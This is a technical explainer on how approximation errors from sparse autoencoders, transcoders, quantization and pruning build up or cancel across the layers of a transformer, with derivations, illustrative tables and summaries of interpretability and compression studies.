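# How approximation errors accumulate when tracing or reconstructing computation across many layers of a transformer

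## What is approximated when a transformer is explained layer by layer

A transformer is the type of neural network used in almost all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long vector of numbers, passes these vectors through a series of layers, and uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain these predictions by the computation inside the network. Anyone with the weights can run that computation exactly, but nobody can understand it just by inspecting it, because it involves billions of multiplications per token and the individual units rarely correspond to anything a person could name. Researchers therefore approximate it, either by replacing parts of the network with simpler parts whose pieces have recognizable meanings or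 by using gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to a prediction. Since the layers run in sequence, an error at one layer affects the input of every later layer, so an approximation that looks good at each layer separately can be poor for the model as a whole.

### The residual stream

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it:

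$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, and $F_l$ is everything the layer adds. The addition happens in two steps, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write out separately. An attention layer adds its output first, and an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron) then reads the result and adds its own, so that

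$$F_l(x_l) = \mathrm{Attn}_l(x_l) + \mathrm{MLP}_l\big(x_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(x_l)\big)$$

Some models, such as the Pythia family, run the attention and MLP sublayers in parallel on the same input. This changes the formula slightly but doesn't affect the argument.

Attention is the only part that moves information between token positions. Each attention head computes a set of weights, its attention pattern, which determines how much the current position takes from each earlier one. The MLP layer processes each position separately. It uses a matrix to map the vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and uses another matrix to map the result back to the original size. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mainly routes and combines information, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve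 factual knowledge. Normalization rescales the stream to a standard size before it enters an attention or MLP layer. For a fixed input, this is division by a number, plus some linear operations that can be folded into the neighboring weights. But the number depends on the input, so doubling one component of the stream does not double its contribution to the next layer's input.

Applying the update repeatedly gives the stream at any depth as a sum:

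$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} F_k(x_k)$$

The sum is exact, and it lets people speak of a layer's "contribution", but it is easy to misread because its terms are not independent. $F_7$ takes $x_7$ as input, and $x_7$ includes the outputs of layers 0 to 6, so distorting one term changes all the later ones.

### Dictionaries: autoencoders and transcoders

Single neurons make bad units of explanation because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. A dictionary is an attempt to undo this spreading with a trained set of features. Only a few features are active at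 a time, and each should stand for one thing.

The oldest kind in this line of work is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It encodes an activation vector $x$ into feature activations $z$ and decodes them back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of $W_{enc}$ is one feature's encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature activates, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is a decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds to the output. The vector $z$ is much longer than $x$. Shu and colleagues mention dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B, which are 8 and 32 times the width of that model's residual stream. Training minimizes

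$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|z\|_1$$

where the second term penalizes activity and $\alpha$ sets the price. A higher $\alpha$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Error is thus part of the bargain: a dictionary buys its readability with accuracy. The penalty also pushes all activations down somewhat, including those of features that are plainly present. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage, for example with JumpReLU, a function that passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero.

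An SAE returns an approximation of what it took in. It describes the state of the model at one place and leaves the step to the next place unexplained. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target: it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. Dunefsky and colleagues train it on

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1, \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

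A transcoder that writes only to its own layer is a per-layer transcoder. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) of Anthropic used in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature reads the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $a^l$ for the feature activations at layer $l$ and $\hat{y}^l$ for the predicted MLP output there,

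$$a^l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{l}\,x^l), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{dec}^{\,l' \to l}\,a^{l'}$$

Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. A model of $L$ layers needs $L$ encoders and $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, so the compute required rises steeply with depth.

People who trace circuits, the chains of features that lead from a prompt to an answer, mostly prefer transcoders to SAEs, and the reason lies in the MLP nonlinearity. Suppose an SAE feature sits before an MLP layer and another sits after it. The influence of one on the other runs through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, and the derivative that expresses this influence takes a different value on every input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the case of a feature for Polish surnames that turns out, on one prompt, to drive a later feature. Nothing in that result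 tells the researcher whether English surnames would drive it as well, or whether there are prompts where the surname feature is active and the later one stays silent. A transcoder bridges the nonlinearity, because its features already contain the step from MLP input to MLP output. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same position becomes

$$z_i(x)\;\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

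with $d_i$ the decoder vector of the earlier feature and $e_j$ the encoder vector of the later one. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.4, an activation of 3 contributes 1.2 and an activation of 5 contributes 2.0, on this prompt and on every other.

The fixed weight gives the later feature's value before ReLU or the threshold, it describes the transcoder rather than the MLP layer itself, and normalization still rescales it from prompt to prompt. A path through an attention head is also multiplied by the attention weight, which varies with the prompt unless the researcher freezes it. Switching from SAEs to transcoders doesn't seem to make features much harder to interpret. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for an SAE. The samples are too small for that difference to be meaningful,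 but a large drop in interpretability would have been visible.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) also shorten the chains. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while their CLT put all of these features in layer 1. The CLT's graph is simpler, but the original model may build up the Copenhagen signal layer by layer, in which case the CLT gets the same result by a different route and its graph hides the model's intermediate steps.

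A replacement model is a transformer run from start to end with dictionaries in place of all its MLP layers and its attention unchanged.

### Patching and gradients

The most direct way to find out what a component does is to interfere with it. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the activation of some component with a reference value, lets the rest of the computation proceed and records how the output changes. Barez and colleagues write the effect of a component $S$ as

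$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

where $M$ is a single number taken from the output, such as the difference between the scores of a right and a wrong answer. The reference value $\tilde{h}_S$ usually comes from a run on an altered prompt; zero and the average activation are common alternatives. The result is a measurement and involves no approximation, but every component requires a run of its own, and a model with a dictionary at each layer can have millions of features.

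Gradient attribution estimates the effect of patching each component by multiplying the gradient of the output with respect to the component's activation by the change patching would make to that activation. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effects for all components, regardless of how many there are.

### A substitute and a tangent

Dictionaries and gradients produce different kinds of error. A dictionary replaces a layer with a simpler function, while a gradient approximates the layer's own function by its tangent at one point. If a layer computes $x^2$, its tangent at $x = 3$ is $6x - 9$, which is exact at 3 but gives 12 instead of 12.25 at 3.5, and 21 instead of 25 at 5. The substitute function $x^2 + 0.5$ is 0.5 too high everywhere, but it predicts the effect of any change in $x$ exactly.

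An approximation can be judged by whether it reproduces the model's output and by whether it responds to changes as the model does. Doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement under perturbation mechanistic faithfulness, and they point out that even a CLT with zero error on its training data could have learned a different function from the model's and fail on unfamiliar inputs. Real dictionaries, unlike the idealized substitute above, fall short on both. Some methods also combine the two kinds of approximation. The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* use dictionaries for the MLP layers, hold attention patterns and normalization factors constant, and add correction terms for the dictionaries' errors.

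Depth complicates both dictionary replacement and gradient approximation. A dictionary at layer 10 is trained on streams from the original model, but in a replacement model it receives a stream that all the earlier dictionaries have altered. Its own error adds to theirs, and may be larger than usual because it was not trained on such inputs. A gradient through ten layers is a product of ten local slopes, all taken at the activations of the undisturbed run. Once a real change moves the stream at layer 2, the slopes recorded from layer 3 onward no longer correspond to the model's current activations. Errors do not necessarily grow, because a later layer can shrink a disturbance as well as enlarge it, so whether they grow has to be measured.

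### How researchers measure the error

Some measures compare activation vectors. Normalized squared error divides the squared error of the reconstruction by the error of a trivial guess:

$$\frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

with $\bar{x}$ the average activation over the dataset. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than guessing the average every time. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports this quantity as the fraction of variance unexplained. Cosine similarity, $x \cdot \hat{x} / (\|x\|\,\|\hat{x}\|)$, compares directions and ignores length. A reconstruction that points exactly the right way but is half as long as it should be gets a perfect cosine of 1, while its squared error is a quarter of the squared length of $x$. Both measures also work on changes: one can compare the shift that an intervention causes in the original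 model with the shift it causes in the approximation.

Other measures compare predictions. KL divergence takes the original model's probabilities $p$ and the altered model's probabilities $q$ over all possible next tokens $v$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two models' output distributions are identical. Top-1 agreement, the share of cases in which both models rank the same token first, is easier to grasp but coarse. If the original gives two tokens 51% and 49% and the replacement reverses them, this counts as a disagreement even though the KL divergence is below 0.001. A top token that falls from 95% to 40% but stays on top counts as agreement, with a divergence of about 0.7 if the other tokens keep their relative shares. The choice of prompts also matters. Ameisen and colleagues counted only tokens that the original model predicted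 correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases. Barez and colleagues warn that softer measures such as KL divergence may lead to a different assessment of the same CLT.

Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p$ for the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Its increase after a dictionary goes into the model is the delta loss. Many papers convert this increase into a percentage, "loss recovered", which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines as

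$$1 - \frac{CE_{dict} - CE_{orig}}{CE_{zero} - CE_{orig}}$$

$CE_{zero}$ is the loss after zero ablation, that is, with the activation set to zero. A dictionary that always outputs zero scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. The trouble is the denominator. Zeroing the residual stream in the middle of a model wipes out everything the earlier layers wrote, and next to such a wreck almost anything looks good. Invented numbers show the effect:

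| Dictionary replaces | Original loss | Loss with zeros | Loss with dictionary | Increase | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 2.0 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 95% |
| One attention layer's output | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 80% |

The residual-stream dictionary raises the loss four times as much but gets the better score. A loss increase of 0.4 means that the probability of the correct token falls by about a third (in the geometric mean), which is not apparent from a score of "95% recovered". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this bias between sites, notes that zero ablation may be too harsh a baseline, and advises researchers to record the raw losses as well.

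*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, inserted into GPT-4, scored 98.2% on the zero-ablation measure. Yet the resulting loss was what one would expect of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A single autoencoder caused this degradation, and a circuit that spans the network needs a dictionary at many layers.

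Papers differ in which measure they report. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports loss recovered against zero ablation. *Gemma Scope* made delta loss its primary measure, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on the Qwen3 models, reports both delta loss and variance explained. Percentages of loss recovered can be compared across papers only if the original loss and the ablation loss are also reported.

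## How errors made at separate layers combine

### From one layer to the next

A short calculation shows how the accumulated error changes from layer to layer. Write $\hat{F}_l$ for layer $l$ with a dictionary in place of its MLP, and $\hat{x}_l$ for the residual stream of the replacement model. Attention moves information between positions, so $x_l$ here stands for the vectors at all positions together. The accumulated error and the local error are

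$$d_l = \hat{x}_l - x_l, \qquad e_l = \hat{F}_l(x_l) - F_l(x_l)$$

Both models start from the same token embeddings, so $d_0 = 0$. Each adds a layer's output to its own stream, and subtracting one update from the other gives

$$d_{l+1} = d_l + \hat{F}_l(x_l + d_l) - F_l(x_l)$$

The difference on the right has two causes: the dictionary computes a different function from the MLP, and it also receives a different input. The natural way to separate them is

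$$d_{l+1} = d_l + \big[F_l(x_l + d_l) - F_l(x_l)\big] + e_l$$

The inherited error $d_l$ travels along the stream, the bracket is the layer's response to it, and $e_l$ is new. But this equation is exact only if $e_l$ is the dictionary's error on the altered input $x_l + d_l$. With the local error as defined above, on the original input, a remainder is missing:

$$i_l = \big[\hat{F}_l(x_l + d_l) - F_l(x_l + d_l)\big] - \big[\hat{F}_l(x_l) - F_l(x_l)\big]$$

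This is how much the dictionary's error changes when its input changes. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) split the error of models whose weights are stored at reduced precision into the same three parts, which they call propagated error, source error and interaction.

For dictionaries there are two reasons to expect a sizeable remainder. The altered inputs are what Ameisen and colleagues call "off-distribution", and even close to its training data a dictionary can match the MLP's output and still have a different slope. Adding the remainder to the equation turns the model's response into the dictionary's:

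$$d_{l+1} = d_l + \big[\hat{F}_l(x_l + d_l) - \hat{F}_l(x_l)\big] + e_l$$

This version is exact with the local error measured on clean input. (A cross-layer transcoder adds further terms, because a feature that misfires at layer 2 writes directly to the MLP outputs of all later layers as well.)

If the inherited error is small, the response is roughly $\hat{J}_l d_l$, where the Jacobian $\hat{J}_l$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\hat{F}_l$ at $x_l$. Then $d_{l+1} \approx (I + \hat{J}_l)\,d_l + e_l$, and applying this repeatedly gives

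$$d_L \approx \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} (I + \hat{J}_{L-1}) \cdots (I + \hat{J}_{k+1})\; e_k$$

The final error is the sum of the local errors, each multiplied by the Jacobians of all later layers. *WM-Quant* (2026) gives the same formula for compressed world models (networks that predict the next state of an environment), with time steps in place of layers. The formula is accurate there while errors are small, but is only a heuristic once they are large.

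The hats on the Jacobians matter because the replacement model may not shrink errors as the original model does. Suppose that, in some direction, every layer of the original model removes 30% of any disturbance, while the dictionaries don't respond to it. After ten layers, an error of 1 would have shrunk to 0.03 in the original model but would still be 1 in the replacement model. A dictionary may well be this unresponsive. Apart from normalization, the Jacobian of a transcoder is $W_{dec}\,S\,W_{enc}$, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active feature and a 0 for each inactive one. Only the active features respond, so a small disturbance orthogonal to all their encoder vectors has no effect on the transcoder's output. A larger disturbance can switch features on or off. With JumpReLU, a feature that rises past its threshold jumps from zero to a positive value, and the Jacobian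 doesn't include this jump.

### Errors that add, multiply or shrink

The simplest case is a network whose layers do not respond to the inherited error. All the Jacobians are then zero and the local errors add up:

$$d_L = \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} e_k$$

*Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) concludes that systematic bias builds up with depth, while the variances of the separate errors sum. The variances only sum if the errors are uncorrelated. In the derivation, each compressed layer also receives the original input, so the analysis leaves out how later layers respond to errors from earlier ones.

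If layers enlarge the errors they inherit, the errors multiply. This is easy to observe in looped transformers, which send the stream through the same layers several times. *LoopQuant* (2026) compares such models at full precision and with 4-bit weights and activations on math problems. With conventional compression methods, the error jumped around the start of each new pass and at one point exceeded 1.2 times the size of the activations for several layers. Layers damp errors instead when their responses point partly against the error they inherit. Early errors then fade, and the final error comes mostly from the last few layers.

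Direction matters as much as size. If a layer adds $u$ to an inherited error $d$, the new squared norm is

$$\|d + u\|^2 = \|d\|^2 + \|u\|^2 + 2\,\langle d, u\rangle$$

When a layer adds an error of norm 1 to an inherited error of norm 3, the result has norm 4 if the two point the same way, about 3.2 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposed. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost orthogonal, so the combined norm of unrelated errors grows only with the square root of their number. But errors with a common cause can line up. For example, if several layers reinforce the same direction in the residual stream and the sparsity penalty makes every dictionary underestimate it, each local error removes a bit more of the component along that direction.

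Even if each layer's error only slightly opposes the inherited error, the effect over many layers is large. If each layer adds an error of norm 1 whose cosine with the inherited error is −0.2, the norm of the total error levels off at 2.5, however many layers follow.

### An example with 17 layers

A small calculation shows how the size, direction and gain of errors combine. Suppose 17 layers each introduce an error of norm 1, and each layer multiplies the errors from earlier layers by the same gain $g$. These numbers are invented, except that 17 is the number of MLP layers Ameisen and colleagues replaced in their 18-layer model, whose first layer has no MLP. The first error passes through 16 later layers and the last through none. If all the errors point the same way, the total error has norm $1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{16}$. If they are mutually orthogonal, its norm is the square root of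 $1 + g^2 + g^4 + \dots + g^{32}$.

| Gain per layer | Aligned errors | Mutually orthogonal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 17 | 4.1 |
| 1.1 | 40.5 | 10.8 |

The same 17 local errors thus produce totals that differ by a factor of almost 18. The gap grows with depth. With 34 layers, the aligned total is about 245 at $g = 1.1$ but only 9.7 at $g = 0.9$, where it stays below 10 at any depth.

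Real models break most of these assumptions. Local errors differ in size from layer to layer and from token to token. More importantly, each layer's Jacobian stretches some directions and shrinks others, so a layer has no single gain, and the angles between errors change. The errors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but after a layer that triples the first coordinate they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Normalization in later layers also rescales the stream to a standard size, so an error of norm 17 does much less damage in a stream of norm 500 than in one of norm 50.

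One can avoid assuming a constant gain by looking for a guaranteed upper limit. By the triangle inequality, the linearized error is at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{L-1} \|I + \hat{J}_{L-1}\| \cdots \|I + \hat{J}_{k+1}\|\;\|e_k\|$$

where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) cites earlier bounds of this type for compressed networks, some with one worst-case norm for the whole network and others with a separate norm for each layer. Such bounds are safe but usually far too pessimistic, because they assume that every error lies along the direction that each later layer stretches most, and that all the errors end up aligned. The same work cites probabilistic analyses that use averages and variances instead. These come closer to typical behavior but no longer guarantee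 anything about a particular prompt.

### Three ways to test replaced layers

How much of the recursion a test includes depends on the input that the dictionaries receive. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, distinguish three evaluation protocols:

| Protocol | MLP layers replaced | Input to each dictionary | Errors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | One | Original stream | One local error and the original model's response to it |
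| Clean-input | All | Original stream | All local errors, without any response from the dictionaries |
| Error-propagating | All | Stream altered by earlier dictionaries | All local errors and all the dictionaries' responses |

Evaluating a single layer measures one term of the sum above, with the original Jacobians $J_l$ in place of $\hat{J}_l$. Most published scores for individual dictionaries come from such tests, so they don't measure how the errors of different layers align or how those errors affect the other dictionaries' outputs.

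In clean-input evaluation every dictionary contributes its local error but cannot react to the errors of the others. If attention runs on the altered stream, its response remains:

$$d_{l+1} = d_l + \big[\mathrm{Attn}_l(x_l + d_l) - \mathrm{Attn}_l(x_l)\big] + e_l$$

If the attention outputs also come from the original run, the local errors add together. Error-propagating evaluation uses the full recursion. It is the only one of the three evaluations that tests the replacement model on its own, because the other two require activations from the original model.

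Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the three protocols would give similar results for a perfectly faithful replacement. Much of the difference between clean-input and error-propagating scores therefore comes from how the dictionaries respond to altered inputs. Either score can be higher, because a dictionary may learn to cancel the errors of earlier ones. Transcoders trained under one protocol do in fact perform much worse under another.

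### A theorem about pruned models

Pruning shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective*, argue that it leads to a "reconstruction error explosion", in which errors from early layers grow as they pass through later ones. Their theorem on the cumulative effect is about the squared error of layer $i$,

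$$E_i = \|W_i X_i - \tilde{W}_i \tilde{X}_i\|_F^2$$

where $W_i$ is the layer's weight matrix, $X_i$ its input, the tilde marks the pruned versions, and the norm is the sum of all squared entries. Adding and subtracting $\tilde{W}_{i+1} X_{i+1}$ at the next layer splits the error into a new part, $(W_{i+1} - \tilde{W}_{i+1})X_{i+1}$, and an inherited part, $\tilde{W}_{i+1}(X_{i+1} - \tilde{X}_{i+1})$. Huang and colleagues drop the cross term between the two parts, then drop the new part, and arrive at

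$$E_{i+1} > \sigma_{\min}^2(\tilde{W}_{i+1})\;E_i$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value, the smallest factor by which the matrix scales the length of any vector. A larger error at one layer therefore raises a lower bound on the error at the next layer.

This is a much weaker claim than an explosion. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.1, the bound is only 1% of the previous layer's squared error, and after ten such layers it is $10^{-20}$ of the original. Errors that shrink at every layer are compatible with it. The proof also depends on assumptions that transformers do not satisfy:

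- It treats the output of one layer, $W_i X_i$, as the input of the next, so the algebra contains no skip connection and no nonlinearity.
- It ignores the cross term on the grounds that the matrices are large. That term is the inner product that determines whether errors reinforce or cancel each other, and large matrices don't make it small unless the errors are unrelated.
- It needs a positive smallest singular value. The supporting lemma uses the smallest *non-zero* one, which isn't enough: the matrix (1 0) has 1 as its only singular value, yet it maps the column vector (0, 1) to zero. A matrix with more inputs than outputs, such as the one that maps an MLP's wide hidden layer back to the stream, always erases some directions.

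Something similar does hold for residual networks. By the same kind of argument, the linearized recursion gives

$$\|d_{l+1}\| \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(I + \hat{J}_l)\,\|d_l\| - \|e_l\|$$

The identity matrix, which comes from the skip connection, strengthens the bound because an inherited error can disappear only if something cancels it, but the minus sign weakens the bound because the new local error may do the cancelling. If we ignore attention, a transcoder leaves the part of $d_l$ that no active encoder picks up in the stream in full, unless a new error happens to remove it. An SAE placed on the residual stream, by contrast, replaces the whole stream with its output and has no skip connection around it, so it erases the parts of a small inherited error that its active features don't pick up. Neither case implies that errors must grow.

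To prove that early layers should lose fewer weights than late ones, Huang and colleagues assume that errors grow from layer to layer. They write $E_{i+1} = c\,E_i + f(s_i)$, where $f(s_i)$ is the error caused by pruning a fraction $s_i$ of the weights and $c$ is greater than 1. Their criterion is the sum of the errors at all layers, so early errors count for more with any positive $c$, because they carry into more layers. If only the error at the last layer matters, the conclusion depends on $c$. When $c$ is below 1, early errors shrink as they pass through later layers, so the late layers should lose fewer weights.

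Their rule works well when pruning is severe. With 70% of the weights of LLaMA2-7B removed, it lowered perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) from 74.3 to 22.2, about as good as the result of an extensive search over possible allocations. With 50% removed, it lowered perplexity only from 6.92 to 6.82. This is decent evidence that damage to early layers does serious harm in heavily pruned models. Error accumulation would explain this, but early layers could also be more fragile for some other reason.

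### What happens in quantized models

Quantization stores the weights of a model as less precise numbers, often with only 3 or 4 bits each. Like dictionary replacement, it introduces a small error at every layer, and researchers can run the compressed model next to the original and track the difference. Zhou and colleagues did this for five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, quantized to 3 bits. They describe the accumulated error with a single number per layer, $R_l$, the squared error divided by the squared size of the stream, and approximate its growth by

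$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l\,R_l + Q_l$$

$Q_l$ is the relative squared error that the quantized layer makes on clean input, and $G_l$ is the gain applied to the inherited error. Because the errors are squared, the gain of 1.1 in the example above corresponds to $G_l = 1.21$ if the stream's size stays the same.

Inherited error was the largest component in the early, middle and late thirds of the network. In the middle layers, the smaller models persistently amplified it, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or damped it slightly. The larger models also made smaller local errors, so the difference in amplification alone does not explain why the 14-billion-parameter model kept 88% of its benchmark performance while the smallest kept only 31%. The approximation tracked the observed error closely even though it omits the interaction and the cross terms.

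In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit format, which lowered its average accuracy on six benchmarks by only 0.43 percentage points. They then did the same to an untrained copy with random weights. The rounding errors in the weights were almost the same size in both models, but the final error in the residual stream was 5.5 times as large in the untrained one. Small local errors therefore can't fully explain the trained model's robustness.

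The difference comes largely from the inner product between the error a layer adds and the error it inherits. In the untrained model, the two errors were almost exactly orthogonal. In the trained model, the added error tended to oppose the inherited one, and over the first 48 of 64 layers this cancelled about half of what the added errors would otherwise have contributed to the squared norm. To test whether this opposition matters causally, Chen and colleagues kept the size of each added error in layers 17 to 48 but rotated it to be orthogonal to the inherited one, which raised the final relative error to 2.9 times its normal value. Reversing the added errors wherever they opposed the inherited one raised it to 8.4 times. These averages exclude about 0.28% of token positions, where the usual correction failed and the size of the residual stream was badly off.

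This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues being able to ignore the cross terms, because the two groups split the error differently. The "added error" of Chen and colleagues includes the layer's response to the inherited error, which Zhou and colleagues count as part of the gain. When Chen and colleagues separated this response from the layer's local error, measured on clean input, the response accounted for 99.9% of the cancellation, although both parts were of similar size. Local errors were thus close to orthogonal to the inherited error on average, and the damping came from the layers' response to a disturbed input.

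The quantization results suggest that a trained transformer corrects many small errors by itself, which helps when a dictionary replaces a single layer and the rest stay intact. But they can't be used to predict how fast errors grow in a replacement model, because a quantized layer has nearly the same weights as the original and so responds to a disturbance in nearly the same way. A transcoder has different weights and was trained to match the MLP's outputs, which doesn't require it to reproduce the MLP's corrective response. When transcoders replace all the MLP layers, only the attention layers are certain to keep the weights they were trained with.

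Several quantization methods try to repair errors layer by layer. They feed each layer the already distorted input and adjust its weights so that the output matches the original model's. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) shows that this can increase the error, because the inherited error and the new rounding error may have been cancelling each other. For example, if the inherited error contributes +3 to an output and rounding contributes −2, the total error is +1, and removing only the inherited part changes it to −2. Similarly, a better dictionary at one layer can make a replacement model worse if the old dictionary's error was offsetting another error.

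## How trained transformers damp or amplify a disturbance

### A growing residual stream

How much a disturbance matters to a layer depends on the size of the residual stream, because normalization divides the stream by its size before the layer reads it. In RMSNorm, the simplest common variant, the layer receives (apart from learned weights)

$$N(x) = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

with $n$ the width of the stream. A small error $d$ in the stream changes this input by approximately

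$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\|x\|}\left(d - \frac{\langle x, d\rangle}{\|x\|^2}\,x\right)$$

So normalization removes the part of the error that points along $x$ and divides the rest by the norm of the stream. For example, an error that makes the stream 10% longer doesn't change the next layer's input.

In trained models, the norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially*, ran dozens of prompts through the 48-layer GPT2-XL and found that the norm rose by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, ending almost five times as large. But the norm grows faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2 models, falls again near the end in some EleutherAI models, and follows a different curve at the first token position. Heimersheim and Turner guess that the stream grows because each layer reads it after normalization, which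 makes an old feature hard to cancel exactly. In their view, a layer can more easily make the old feature relatively small by writing new features 4.5% larger.

The table follows a disturbance of norm 10 that enters a residual stream of norm 100 at layer 5. In the first case the later layers pass it on unchanged, and in the second each later layer enlarges it by 10%. Only the stream's growth rate comes from GPT2-XL.

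| Layer | Norm of the stream | Share of a disturbance passed on unchanged | Share of a disturbance that grows 10% per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 17 | 170 | 5.9% | 19% |
| 29 | 288 | 3.5% | 34% |
| 41 | 488 | 2.1% | 63% |

In such a model, an error grows relative to the residual stream only if a layer enlarges it by more than 4.5%. In the squared relative measure that Zhou and colleagues used for quantized models, a layer that leaves the size of the error unchanged has a gain $G_l$ of 0.92.

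Later layers may still respond as strongly despite this dilution. Heimersheim and Turner cite *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, which found that the weights that write to the stream grow with depth while the weights that read from it stay about the same size. If the writing weights grow as fast as the stream, they offset the dilution. Layer 41 receives the disturbance at a fifth of the strength that layer 5 did, but its writing weights are five times as large, so its response has the same absolute size but is a smaller share of the stream.

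Growth of the residual stream dilutes old errors, but new errors grow with it, because later layers write larger outputs and a dictionary with the same relative error makes a larger absolute one. Suppose that 36 layers each add an error equal to 1% of the current stream and that all later layers pass it on unchanged. If the stream stayed the same size, the total error would be 36% of the final stream if the errors were aligned and 6% if they were mutually orthogonal. If the stream grew by 4.5% per layer, the totals would be 18.5% and 3.4%, so growth would roughly halve the accumulated error.

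### Flat regions with sharp edges

The formula above is a linear approximation that holds for small disturbances. Several researchers have moved an activation step by step over long distances and found that the output typically changes very little at first, then changes abruptly.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated the residual stream of GPT-2 small toward random directions while keeping its length constant. They did this near the start of the model, at the last token of a ten-token text. The KL divergence of the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the vector by 68% of its own length. They call this flat region an activation plateau, and they found none when they started from artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution. At the same place in the same model, Giglemiani, Petrova and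 colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, measured a typical norm of about 56 and an average distance of about 40 between activations from different texts, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 42°. A random disturbance can therefore be about as large as the average difference between two texts' activations before the predictions change much.

The direction of the disturbance seems to matter too. Heimersheim and Mendel found that the output changed earlier when they moved an activation toward another real activation than when they moved it toward a random one. Giglemiani and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 disturbances of each type. The steepest change came after a distance of about 21 toward real activations and 26 toward random ones. Heimersheim has since noted that he is less confident in this result, because later work with better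 baselines might explain most of the difference.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real activations. They ran two prompts that differ in the last token, took the activations $A$ and $B$ after the first layer, and continued the first run from the mixture $A + \alpha(B - A)$ for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At each step they measured how far the final activation had moved from its original value. With endings as different as "very" and "in" after "The house at the end of the street was", the final activation hardly moved at first, jumped somewhere on the way and then hardly moved again. With endings as similar as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it moved at a nearly constant rate. Their interpretation is that similar prompts lie within the same stable region and dissimilar ones in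 different regions. (The curves show shares of the total change, so a straight line may also belong to a change that is small throughout.)

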